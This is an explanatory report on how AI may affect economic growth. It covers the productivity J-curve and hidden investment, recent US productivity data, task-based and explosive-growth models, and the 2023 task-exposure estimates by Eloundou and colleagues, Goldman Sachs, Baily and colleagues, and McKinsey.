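| 5 | 250 | 735 | 12,763 | +0.16 |
| 6 | 220 | 955 | 13,401 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 140 | 1,095 | 14,071 | +0.29 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,265 | 16,289 | +0.07 |

In year 2, hidden investment rises by 65, which is worth 19.5 at a price of 0.3. The 80 units of new capital yield 9.6. The difference of 9.9 is 0.09 percent of output, so measured growth is 0.09 percentage points too low. In year 7, hidden investment falls by 80, which frees resources worth 24 for recorded production, and new capital yields another 16.8. Together, these make measured growth 0.29 percentage points too high.

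Mismeasurement affects labour productivity slightly differently. Extra output from capital counts as labour productivity even if the capital is unrecorded, so the only error comes from leaving hidden investment out of output. Measured growth is too low while that investment rises and too high while it falls, and the two errors roughly cancel.

These errors were probably small for AI in 2017. Companies had spent about $80 billion on self-driving vehicles over three years and had almost nothing to sell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that this could have lowered measured labour productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. The slowdown they wanted to explain was 1.5 points, so unmeasured investment in AI could account for only a small part of it. Their explanation depended mainly on gains that had not yet arrived.

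The error is larger for computing as a whole. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimated that counting the hidden investments that accompanied computer hardware and software would put US TFP 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. This gap in the level of productivity built up over many years, so it would help explain the slowdown only if it widened faster after 2004 than before.

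Estimates of hidden capital are also uncertain because nobody observes it directly. In an earlier study, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that each dollar of a firm's computer capital was associated with about ten dollars of stock-market value, and they attributed most of the difference to hidden assets. But investors also pay more for firms that face little competition, and sometimes they are too optimistic.

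### The argument and its critics

The optimistic case assumes that slow productivity growth in one decade is a poor predictor of growth in the next, that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies raise productivity only after long and costly reorganisation. If all three assumptions are true, low productivity growth in 2017 was no reason to expect AI to have little effect.

For the first premise, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared US labour productivity growth over ten-year periods since 1948 with growth in the previous ten years. An extra percentage point of growth in one decade went with only 0.09 points more in the next, and past growth explained less than 1 percent of the variation. But their 50 observations overlap heavily, since the data cover fewer than seven separate decades. With the larger of their two standard errors, the true value of the 0.09 estimate could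 be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.65, so the data don't rule out that slow growth tends to persist.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, expected slow productivity growth to continue. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe his view, productivity growth had been in long-run decline, and the computer boom of 1995 to 2004 was a one-time exception. Gordon did not expect technological progress to stop, but he saw the slow growth after 2004 as normal. The optimists accepted the same statistics but disagreed with him about the boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought that computers, as a general-purpose technology, had raised productivity growth once firms reorganised to use them, and that AI could do the same.

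Gordon's doubts are mostly about the second premise. AI in 2017 could recognise images and speech, but few firms had changed how they worked because of it, so calling it a general-purpose technology was itself a forecast. The evidence for this premise is much stronger now. In November 2026 four economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, concluded that AI appears to have all three characteristics of a general-purpose technology. Their staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites high and growing adoption, new products built around AI, and rapid improvement in the models.

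The third premise relies on electricity and computers, which economists study because they succeeded. A technology that disappoints also goes through high hopes and low productivity in its first 20 years, and during that time productivity figures alone can't distinguish it from one that will succeed. The history shows that a large gain can follow a long wait, but not how likely that is.

### Evidence that could count against the theory

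Low productivity today is weak evidence against a theory that predicts low measured productivity now and high productivity later. When Carollo and colleagues reported that AI had done little for productivity so far, Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, called this no surprise and still expected the gains to come, an answer an optimist could also have given in 2017.

In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Stephen Messer (2026), who founded an AI company, argued that each technology spreads faster than the last. He predicted that productivity growth would pick up in five to eight years, compared with 15 for computers. If ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is the starting point, the prediction would fail without an acceleration by the end of 2030. Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave no such date for AI, which makes their version of the theory harder to test.

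Economists can also test the J-curve earlier. If it holds, firms should be spending heavily on training and redesign, because this hidden investment builds the capital that later raises productivity. Firms that adopted AI early should become less productive at first and then overtake the others. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas writes that work by Kristina McElheran and colleagues suggests the cost of integrating AI does hide gains in this way. Imas also cites a survey in which only 36 percent of workers felt properly trained to use AI, so many firms may not have made the investment yet.

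The clearest sign that the hopes for AI were false would be productivity growth that stayed low for several years after the spending levelled off. Once hidden investment stops growing, it no longer holds measured growth down, and the capital should be paying off.

Official data are poorly suited to these tests. Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US national accounts have no separate entry for AI. They estimated its effect indirectly by comparing industries, and found evidence in their main model that AI raises productivity. The result became less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

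### Has the upswing begun?

US productivity growth has risen in recent years, and economists disagree about how much of the rise is due to AI. Carollo and colleagues, working mostly in June 2026, found that AI's effects on aggregate productivity "appear to be small so far". They attributed the rise mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and noted that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still thought AI would probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson also placed the benefits later, saying in November 2026 that AI investment was raising demand and inflation, while productivity gains might ease inflation only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

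Brynjolfsson thinks the upswing has started. Imas reported in March 2026 that Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, had come to agree after official figures were revised upward. Imas agreed too. Furman calculated that labour productivity had grown by 2.8 percent over the past year, 2.5 percent a year over two years and 2.2 percent a year over six. It was 2.2 percent higher than the CBO had forecast in January 2020.

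Furman's figures are more consistent with the Federal Reserve paper than they first appear. If growth averaged 2.2 percent over six years and 2.5 percent over the last two, it averaged about 2.05 percent over the first four, when few firms used generative AI. The rate had been 1.3 percent from 2005 to 2016. About 0.75 percentage points of the total 1.2-point rise therefore came before AI was in wide use, and 0.45 came after.

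Productivity growth would probably have risen somewhat even without AI. In the regression by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a decade of 1.3 percent growth is followed on average by one of about 2.1 percent, because growth tends to return to its long-run mean. Growth since 2020 has been close to 2.1 percent. This is faster than Gordon expected, but it does not show that the optimists were right about the cause.

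The remaining 0.45 points are a rough upper limit on AI's measured contribution. This limit is more than four times the 0.1 points a year that Acemoglu's estimate implies for labour productivity, and about as much as Goldman Sachs, in 2023, expected AI to add in 2034.

One sector could account for much of the recent rise in national productivity growth. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, rose by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it makes up roughly 7 percent of the economy. Six extra percentage points of growth there would add about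 0.4 points to national productivity growth. Some of the increase probably comes from selling AI rather than using it, because a data centre that installs more servers raises its output per worker without making any other firm more efficient. The 13.7 percent figure also covers only one year.

Firms' own reports point to gains of a similar size. Imas summarises a survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs whose answers implied that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The finance chiefs expected these effects to roughly double in 2026. However, the survey measured productivity by revenue and attributed most of the gain to new products and better ways of reaching customers. A firm that wins customers from a rival has more revenue per worker, but total output may not rise.

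Other studies have found no effect at the national level. In March 2026, Goldman Sachs analysts found "no meaningful relationship" between AI and economy-wide productivity, but gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and could rule out effects of more than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Their result, which Imas also summarises, is weaker evidence about productivity because employers may keep the gains for some time before wages change. It also predates most use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

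AI has probably contributed something to the recent pickup, but less than half of it. The J-curve is a reason to think the true effect is larger than the measured one. In the imaginary economy, measured growth is too low until year 4, when hidden investment is no longer doubling but is still growing by 38 percent. If most American firms have barely begun to reorganise, their hidden investment is probably still in its fastest-growing phase, and the official figures omit part of what AI already helps to produce.

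## Growth theory for automation before ChatGPT

The J-curve describes when a technology's gains appear in the statistics. Over the same years, growth theorists studied how large those gains could become if machines took over more human work, and whether growth could speed up permanently. Their models divide the economy into tasks performed by either people or machines, and many later forecasts of AI's effect on growth use some version of this approach.

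### Production as a set of tasks

The economist Joseph Zeira set out the simplest model of this kind in 1998. An economy produces its output by completing many tasks, such as ploughing fields, keeping accounts and driving trucks. People do each task until someone invents a machine for it, and from then on capital does it. Total output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where A is TFP, K is capital and L is labour. The only change from the standard equation is that α, which economists usually fix at one-third, is now the share of tasks that machines do, so automation raises it.

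In the long run, output per worker grows by g / (1 − α) a year, where g is the growth rate of A and α is the share of tasks that machines do. If A grows by 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the tasks, 2 percent when they do half and 4 percent when they do three-quarters. Growth is faster when machines do more of the tasks because a society can use extra output to build more machines but not to add workers.

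Zeira's model fits the long history of automation but not the history of growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) points out that the model implies growth and capital's share of income should both rise as automation spreads. In the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the 20th century, despite tractors, assembly lines and computers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo offered an explanation in a model they circulated in 2016 and published in 2018. In the model, research automates old tasks, which displaces workers, but it also creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable tasks and people do 60 of them, so wages make up 60 percent of income. If firms automate ten of those 60, wages fall to 50 percent of income, and total wages also fall unless output rises by at least a fifth. If 25 new tasks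 then appear that only people can do, people do 75 of the 125 tasks, and wages return to 60 percent of income.

### Why the hardest tasks limit growth

Aghion and colleagues showed that growth can stay steady even without new tasks. Their explanation depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. In Zeira's model this elasticity equals one, so enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. Aghion and colleagues assumed a value below one.

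Take a clinic with two tasks, reading scans and caring for patients, and start with 100 units of each. With an elasticity of one half, its output is

Y = 2 / (1/scans + 1/care)

Now let software read more and more scans while the amount of care stays at 100:

| Scans | Output, elasticity of one half | Output, elasticity of one | Share of spending on scans, elasticity of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
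| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 133 | 141 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 316 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 200 | Unlimited | 0% |

With the lower elasticity, a hundredfold increase in scans does not quite double output. Scans become so cheap that they make up only 1 percent of spending. By Hulten's theorem, a small saving in an activity raises output in proportion to that activity's share of output, so further improvement in scans adds very little. Going from 10,000 scans to 20,000 raises output by 0.5 percent, while 10 percent more care raises it by almost 10 percent.

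Aghion and colleagues argue that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists call this idea Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. As farming became far more productive, for example, it shrank to a tiny share of rich economies. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants have improved only modestly over the same period, because the laws of thermodynamics limit their efficiency.

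Automation still raises output in this model, partly because workers move to the tasks that remain. With an elasticity of one half, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces steady annual growth of 2 percent. After 300 years machines do 95 percent of the tasks, and growth is no faster than before. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, wages still make up about two-thirds of income as automation approaches 100 percent. This result holds only if automation is the only source of progress and does not outpace investment. If automation does outpace investment, almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

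### When AI produces ideas

So far AI only helps to make goods and services. It could also do research, which raises A itself. Growth theorists often write the yearly increase in A as

increase in A = A^φ × R

where R is research effort and φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of R / A^(1−φ). If φ is below one, keeping growth steady takes more and more research as knowledge accumulates.

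If φ is −1 and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, A grows in the long run by 1 / (1 − φ), or 0.5 percent, a year. If AI also takes over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks each year, and the elasticity is again one half, effective research grows by another 2 percent a year. Growth in A triples to 1.5 percent a year but does not keep accelerating. Automating a fixed share of research tasks just once raises the level of A but not its long-run growth rate, because the human part of research becomes the bottleneck.

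If AI does all the research, however, more ideas raise output, which pays for more machines, which produce more ideas. In a simplified version, growth is proportional to A^φ. If φ is 0.5 and growth starts at 2 percent a year, it reaches 4 percent after 50 years and 20 percent after 90, and A becomes infinite in year 100. Growth keeps accelerating until the equation fails, which must happen before year 100 because output cannot become infinite.

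The table gives the main conditions in the models of Aghion and colleagues.

| What machines do | Elasticity of substitution | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of production or research tasks | Below one | Level effect only, if φ is below one |
| A constant fraction of the remaining research tasks, newly automated each year | Below one | Faster but steady growth |
| All production, while technology keeps improving | Any | Growth rises without limit but is finite at any date |
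| All research | Any | Infinite output by a finite date, if φ is above zero |
| Enough of both production and research | Exactly one | Infinite output by a finite date |

In the last case, "enough" means that

η/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) > 1

where α and β are the automated shares of production and research, and η is the percentage by which 1 percent more A raises output. If η is 1 and φ is 0.5, automating half of each is sufficient. If φ is −1, machines must do more than two-thirds of each.

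Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find suggests a low and perhaps negative φ. AI might help if the cause is that no person can learn everything already known in a field. If the cause is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries, AI will face the same shortage. Physical limits also matter. Even if an AI improved its own intelligence without limit, its effect on output would depend on how much it could improve construction, transport and energy.

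A low φ is less of an obstacle if machines also do all ordinary production. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate that 1 percent more research eventually raises US TFP by about 0.32 percent. If doubling the number of machines directly doubles output, the extra research brings output to 2^1.32, or about 2.5, times its original level. Growth would accelerate even if scarce land or energy meant that doubling the machines directly raised output by only a little over 60 percent.

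### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), a revision of a paper he first circulated in 2015, Yale economist William Nordhaus checked whether the US economy was heading toward such an acceleration. He defined the singularity as the point when growth passes 20 percent a year, and argued that it requires an elasticity of substitution above one between information capital, such as computers and software, and other inputs. In his simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, capital improves by 10 percent a year and the number of workers is constant. Growth stays moderate for decades, then rises sharply after about 70 years.

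The model has several consequences that should be visible in advance. Nordhaus looked for them in US data, mostly ending between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | About one | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | TFP growth of 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, far below its 1950s peak | Negative |
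| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Capital fell slowly relative to output after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Faster TFP growth outside information technology, in case statisticians missed gains within it | No broad acceleration | Negative |

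Nordhaus also examined 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This supports Aghion and colleagues' assumption that the elasticity is below one, though the effect is small.

The tests are good evidence that the computers of 1960 to 2014 were not leading to a singularity, but much weaker evidence about later AI. In the simulation, the elasticity is above one from the start, so signs of a singularity build up slowly. If the elasticity rose only when AI became able to do whole jobs, those signs would not appear in earlier data. Nordhaus saw no reason why the elasticity should stay constant.

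### Davidson's case for growth of 30 percent a year

Tom Davidson wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving. Davidson asked whether growth in world output could exceed 30 percent a year by 2100. At that rate, the world economy would double about every two years and eight months.

Davidson's main argument starts from the history of world economic growth, which first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. One explanation for this acceleration is that more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra workers, and growth in the leading economies settled at about 2 percent per person.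 Davidson argues that AI that could do any job would restore the link between output and workers, because an economy could use its output to build more AI workers.

Extending the historical trend gives much earlier dates. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted an equation to 12,000 years of output, which gave a median date of 2043 for the first year of 30 percent growth. Davidson did not rely on this result because the equation assumes that population still grows with output. It also implied growth of about 7 percent in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. The ancient figures are also very uncertain, and may fit a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution as well as a steady acceleration. A single past jump would be a weaker reason than a steady acceleration to expect growth to speed up again.

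Davidson concluded that the probability of explosive growth this century was above 10 percent, and gave a best guess of about 30 percent in an appendix. That guess starts with a 45 percent chance that by 2080 AI can do any job a person can do remotely. Davidson then assigned an 80 percent chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75 percent chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying the three gives 27 percent, and other technologies add about one point. Davidson's appendix puts the probability conditional on such AI at 60 percent, though Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30 percent as conditional on advanced AI.

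Davidson acknowledged that the estimate is fragile and wrote that on another day it might have been 15 or 60 percent. The 45 percent came from forecasts of AI progress, including one based on computing power, so the estimate rests only partly on growth models. Davidson also thought slower growth was at least as likely as an explosion. He saw about a 40 percent chance that income per person would grow by less than 1.5 percent a year, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers.

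### The objections that Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed

Erdil and Besiroglu published their review after ChatGPT's release, but it mostly uses the earlier theory. They examined nine objections to explosive growth and found none decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even".

They argued that even an economy with bottlenecks could grow enormously. Suppose AI makes 90 percent of tasks practically free, and all the workers and equipment move to the other 10 percent. Output rises by a factor of

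f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where f is the share of tasks left and ρ is (elasticity − 1) / elasticity. With f at 0.1 and an elasticity of one half, ρ is −1 and output rises 100-fold. The clinic's output only doubled because its scan readers did not become carers. If they had, it would have quadrupled.

A 100-fold rise is a level effect, so the growth rate depends on how long the rise takes. Growth would average 58 percent a year if the rise took ten years, and just under 10 percent if it took 50. To average 30 percent a year, the rise would have to happen in about 17.5 years.

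The factor of 100 is probably too high, since people and machines cannot all switch to the remaining work. Erdil and Besiroglu also took their range of elasticities from studies of capital and labour in the whole economy, and individual tasks may be harder to substitute for one another. They noted that the work AI could supply was also limited, because all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold.

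Newer models differ on how much bottlenecks limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a 2026 model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which bottlenecks slow growth, and another by Davidson and co-authors in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

Erdil and Besiroglu's other main arguments do not depend on bottlenecks. One is that automating both production and research would accelerate growth. Another is that growth could accelerate even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap to build. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimated the cost at about $15,000, assuming that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second and that AI software is equally efficient. At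 that cost, an economy investing 20 percent of its output would just meet the condition. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. Cheaper chips would make the condition easier to meet, but the calculation omits the cost of robots, which would make it harder.

Regulation was among the objections they took most seriously, though they thought it unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They noted that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery secret, despite banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. The comparison is imperfect because Britain wanted to use the machines itself. A government that restricted AI at home would have more control over the result, though growth could still take off in a country that allowed AI.

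### Why forecasters made little use of the theory

The models describe what would happen if machines took over a given share of tasks, but they don't predict when machines will do so. Aghion and colleagues wanted to set a research agenda, so they assumed different paths of automation to see where each led. They wrote that they had no strong view on how fast automation would proceed. The elasticity and φ are also uncertain, and a small change in either can make the difference between steady and explosive growth. Nordhaus and Davidson did give dates, but Nordhaus got his by extending past trends, and Davidson relied on forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive.

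Official forecasters such as the Congressional Budget Office had to project productivity growth for the next ten years, and the theory implied no large change over that period unless automation suddenly became much faster. Productivity growth had been slowing, and only two of Nordhaus's six tests pointed toward a singularity, which both implied was about a century or more away. He wrote that empirical researchers had not taken unlimited growth seriously because productivity was not accelerating and the models that produced such growth assumed no diminishing returns to research.

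Davidson found that most projections of world output to 2100 assumed that technology would improve at a constant rate, which ruled out an acceleration in growth. In a 2018 survey, experts on average expected world output per person to grow by 2.1 percent a year until 2100, and all of them put the chance of average growth above 6 percent at less than 10 percent. The experts saw growth rates since 1900 in the survey, which did not mention advanced AI.

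## Task exposure and the large estimates of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following June, a bank, three academic economists and a consultancy had each estimated how much systems like it would add to growth. Growth theorists had lacked a good way to find the share of tasks that machines could take over. Forecasters could now go through a list of the tasks in people's jobs and judge whether a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) could help with each one.

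ChatGPT also changed expectations about which work AI would affect. In 2017, McKinsey estimated that technology might understand language as well as the median person by 2027 at the earliest. *The economic potential of generative AI*, which McKinsey published in June 2023, moved that date to 2023. It also raised the estimated share of working time that existing technology could automate, from about 50 percent to 60 to 70 percent. For managing and developing staff, the estimate rose from 16 to 49 percent.

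### What exposure means

Exposure is the share of tasks, weighted by pay or output, that AI could perform or speed up. It differs from adoption, automation and job loss. Suppose a lawyer could draft a contract with AI in two hours instead of four. The task is exposed even if nobody at the firm has tried the software. Adoption begins when the firm uses the software. Automation would mean the software drafts the contract without the lawyer. The lawyer might keep the job in either case, because cheaper contracts could attract more clients.

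The most influential scores came from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). In the title, GPT stands for both generative pre-trained transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and general-purpose technology. The paper used O*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations, along with 2,087 broader activities that recur across jobs.

They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a worker needs for it. The quality had to stay the same, meaning that the person who receives the work would not notice or care about the difference. Each task received one of three labels:

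| Label | Rule | Example from the scoring guide |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure | AI would not halve the time, or quality would fall | Repairing products that failed an inspection |
| Direct exposure | A chat interface alone would halve the time | Applying computing theory to create new technology |
| Exposure through software | Only added software, such as search or image tools, would halve the time | Prescribing allergy medication, with a doctor making the final decision |

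The guide specified a model that could take in only 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. Eloundou and colleagues scored many of the tasks, and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models scored others. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, separately scored the whole list.

About 15 percent of tasks were directly exposed. With added software, the share rose to 47 percent according to the human raters and 56 percent according to GPT-4. If every task took equal time, everyone used AI, and AI exactly halved the time spent on exposed tasks, output per hour would rise by about 8 percent with the chat interface alone and by 31 to 39 percent with the added software. Most of the potential gain therefore depended on software that companies had yet to build.

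The study's best-known result is that 80 percent of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19 percent had jobs in which at least half were. These figures give half weight to tasks that need added software. Based on the human raters' scores, the 19 percent figure falls to 3 percent if those tasks are excluded and rises to 49 percent if they are given full weight.

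Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, the opposite of what Frey and Osborne had expected ten years earlier. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposed tasks.

Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed 81 percent of the time, but they would have agreed 75 percent of the time by chance, because both marked only about one task in seven as exposed. When the definition of exposure included added software, they agreed 82 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. The broader measure is therefore more consistent, although it required raters to imagine software that did not exist.

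The scores could be consistent and still wrong, because the raters knew language models well but had not worked in most of the occupations. When they scored an activity, they usually did not know which jobs it belonged to. Eloundou and colleagues also warned that the whole analysis would fail if jobs cannot be divided into separate tasks.

### Exposure in one occupation

Human raters gave interpreters and translators the highest direct exposure of any occupation, 76.5 percent. Counting tasks that need added software at half weight raised the score to 82.4 percent. Both scores would fit a list of 17 tasks in which 13 are directly exposed, two need added software and two are not exposed.

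The occupational profile *Interpreters and Translators* lists some of the core tasks. The labels below illustrate how the scoring rule works and do not come from the study.

| Task | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check that technical terms are accurate and consistent | Direct | The work is entirely in text |
| Consult dictionaries and other references | Direct | The model can suggest and explain terms |
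| Compile terminology for a translation | Direct | The model can draft the list |
| Resolve conflicts over the meaning of words or practices | Unclear | Easy in a document, hard between two people in a room |
| Interpret speech aloud or in sign language | Software or none | Speech needs extra tools, and the rule excludes work that relies heavily on human contact |
| Keep information confidential | None | AI would save no time |

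Three of the six tasks are clearly exposed, but the list does not show how long each one takes. A court interpreter might spend 80 percent of the day interpreting speech and 20 percent on the three text tasks. Halving the time for those three would save 10 percent of the day. A translator of written documents could save close to half. O*NET OnLine's *Interpreters and Translators* covers both jobs, so both get the same score. Arntz and colleagues made a similar objection to Frey and Osborne in 2016.

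Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones, but they did not weight tasks by hours or pay. They admitted that ignoring the importance of tasks produced some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. These errors matter less for a national average than for a single occupation, because scores that are too high partly offset scores that are too low. They would still bias a growth estimate if exposed tasks generally took less time than other tasks.

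### The first measurements of time saved

Exposure scores show where AI might help but not by how much. The first evidence on the size of the gain came from a few workplace studies and experiments, which Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), in *Machines of mind*, summarised:

| Study | Work | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kalliamvakou (2022) | Programming | Up to twice as fast |
| Noy and Zhang (2023) | Writing | Many tasks about twice as fast |
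| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) | Customer support | 14 percent more productive |

The large gains in programming and writing are compatible with the smaller gain at the customer support call centre, because the former are for single tasks and the latter is for a whole job. If a programmer who spends 30 percent of the week writing code starts writing it twice as fast, the week's work takes 15 percent less time and output per hour rises by about 18 percent.

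The call centre study is the best guide of the three because it measured people doing their normal work. The least experienced workers became over 30 percent more productive, apparently because the system passed on knowledge that others had picked up over years. An economy-wide forecast based on the study would still have to assume that accountants or engineers gain as much as call centre staff.

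### Goldman Sachs

Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs made their own exposure scores. The O*NET database sorts work into 39 general activities, and the team judged that generative AI could do 13 of them, such as processing information, scheduling and paperwork. O*NET also rates difficulty on a scale of 1 to 7. The team assumed AI could handle tasks up to level 4, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building, and excluded jobs that are mostly physical or outdoors.

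By this measure AI could automate a quarter of American work. The share was 46 percent in office administration, 44 percent in law and 6 percent in construction. To estimate the effect on jobs, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would replace the 7 percent of workers with at least half of their tasks exposed. Another 63 percent, with 10 to 49 percent of their tasks exposed, would keep their jobs and become more productive. The remaining 30 percent would see no change.

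They then added up the labour saved, the higher productivity of those who kept their jobs, and the output of displaced workers, most of whom would find slightly less productive work. The total was 1.5 percentage points a year. Without any displacement it would be 1.2, so most of the gain comes from people who stay in their jobs.

Hatzius and colleagues took the productivity gain for those workers from five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, not from the exposure scores. In those studies, annual productivity growth per worker rose by 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. If 63 percent of workers gained 2 points a year, that alone would add about 1.3 points to national growth. But firms that adopt AI early may be growing faster for other reasons, and all five studies predate ChatGPT. Hatzius and colleagues warned that the results were hard to extrapolate.

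The estimate was also very sensitive to what AI could do:

| Assumed AI | Share of US work exposed | Added labour productivity growth, pp a year |
|---|---|---|
| Much less powerful (level 2) | 14% | 0.3 |
| Slightly less powerful | 20% | 0.8 |
| Baseline (level 4) | 25% | 1.5 |
| Slightly more powerful | 26% | 2.4 |
| Much more powerful (level 6) | 27% | 2.9 |

Between the baseline scenario and the one with the most powerful AI, exposure rises by only two percentage points, but the gain nearly doubles. This is probably because AI that can do harder tasks pushes more jobs past the 50 percent cutoff, above which the method counts the worker as replaced. Goldman's result therefore depends heavily on a cutoff that Hatzius and colleagues chose for illustration.

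The report's other headline figure was a 7 percent rise in world GDP, or almost $7 trillion a year. Hatzius and colleagues extended their scores to other countries and estimated an average gain of 1.4 percentage points a year for ten years, which compounds to 15 percent. They did not explain how they got from 15 percent in the countries they covered to 7 percent for the world, though they expected emerging economies to benefit later.

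### Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek

Baily and colleagues used a much simpler calculation. Following Hulten's theorem, they multiplied a 30 percent productivity gain in cognitive work by that work's share of the economy, which is 60 percent measured by wages, to get a level effect of 18 percent.

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, but this has little effect on the result here. The gain is 17 percent if the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and other work is one, and 16 percent if it is one half and nobody changes jobs. The result depends far more on the 30 percent figure, which Baily and colleagues offered as an illustration. It lies between the call centre result and the doubling of speed on single tasks. With the call centre's 14 percent, the same calculation gives 8 percent. The calculation also assumes that AI reaches all cognitive work, over "a decade or two".

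With their extra percentage point a year for faster innovation, and the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of 1.5 percent annual productivity growth as the baseline, the three paths are:

| Output per hour, starting at 100 | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI effect | 116 | 135 |
| Level effect only | 137 | 159 |
| Level and growth effects | 151 | 193 |

After 20 years the growth effect contributes more than the level effect, but Baily and colleagues gave less support for it. They reasoned that if the people behind technical progress become 20 percent more productive, growth should rise by a fifth, from 2 to 2.4 percent. By the same rule, a 30 percent gain would raise growth of 1.5 percent by 0.45 percentage points, and adding a full point would require a 67 percent gain. The rule overstates the increase if new ideas become harder to find.

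### McKinsey

McKinsey estimated that generative AI would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to world labour productivity growth through 2040. It modelled when technology could perform each of about 2,100 activities in 850 occupations, then allowed time for companies to build products, for AI to become cheaper than local labour, and for its use to spread. An English lecturer, for example, might first use AI to draft tests and comments on essays, then gradually edit the drafts less.

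Although existing technology could in theory automate 60 to 70 percent of working time, McKinsey's middle scenario did not reach 50 percent until 2045. That was still eight years earlier than in its previous modelling. As in 2017, McKinsey assumed that displaced workers would find equally productive work.

McKinsey estimated 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year for all automation technologies together. It has also published a range of 0.2 to 3.3 points for that total, with the same estimate for generative AI's contribution. Mistaking the total for generative AI's contribution could overstate that contribution more than fivefold.

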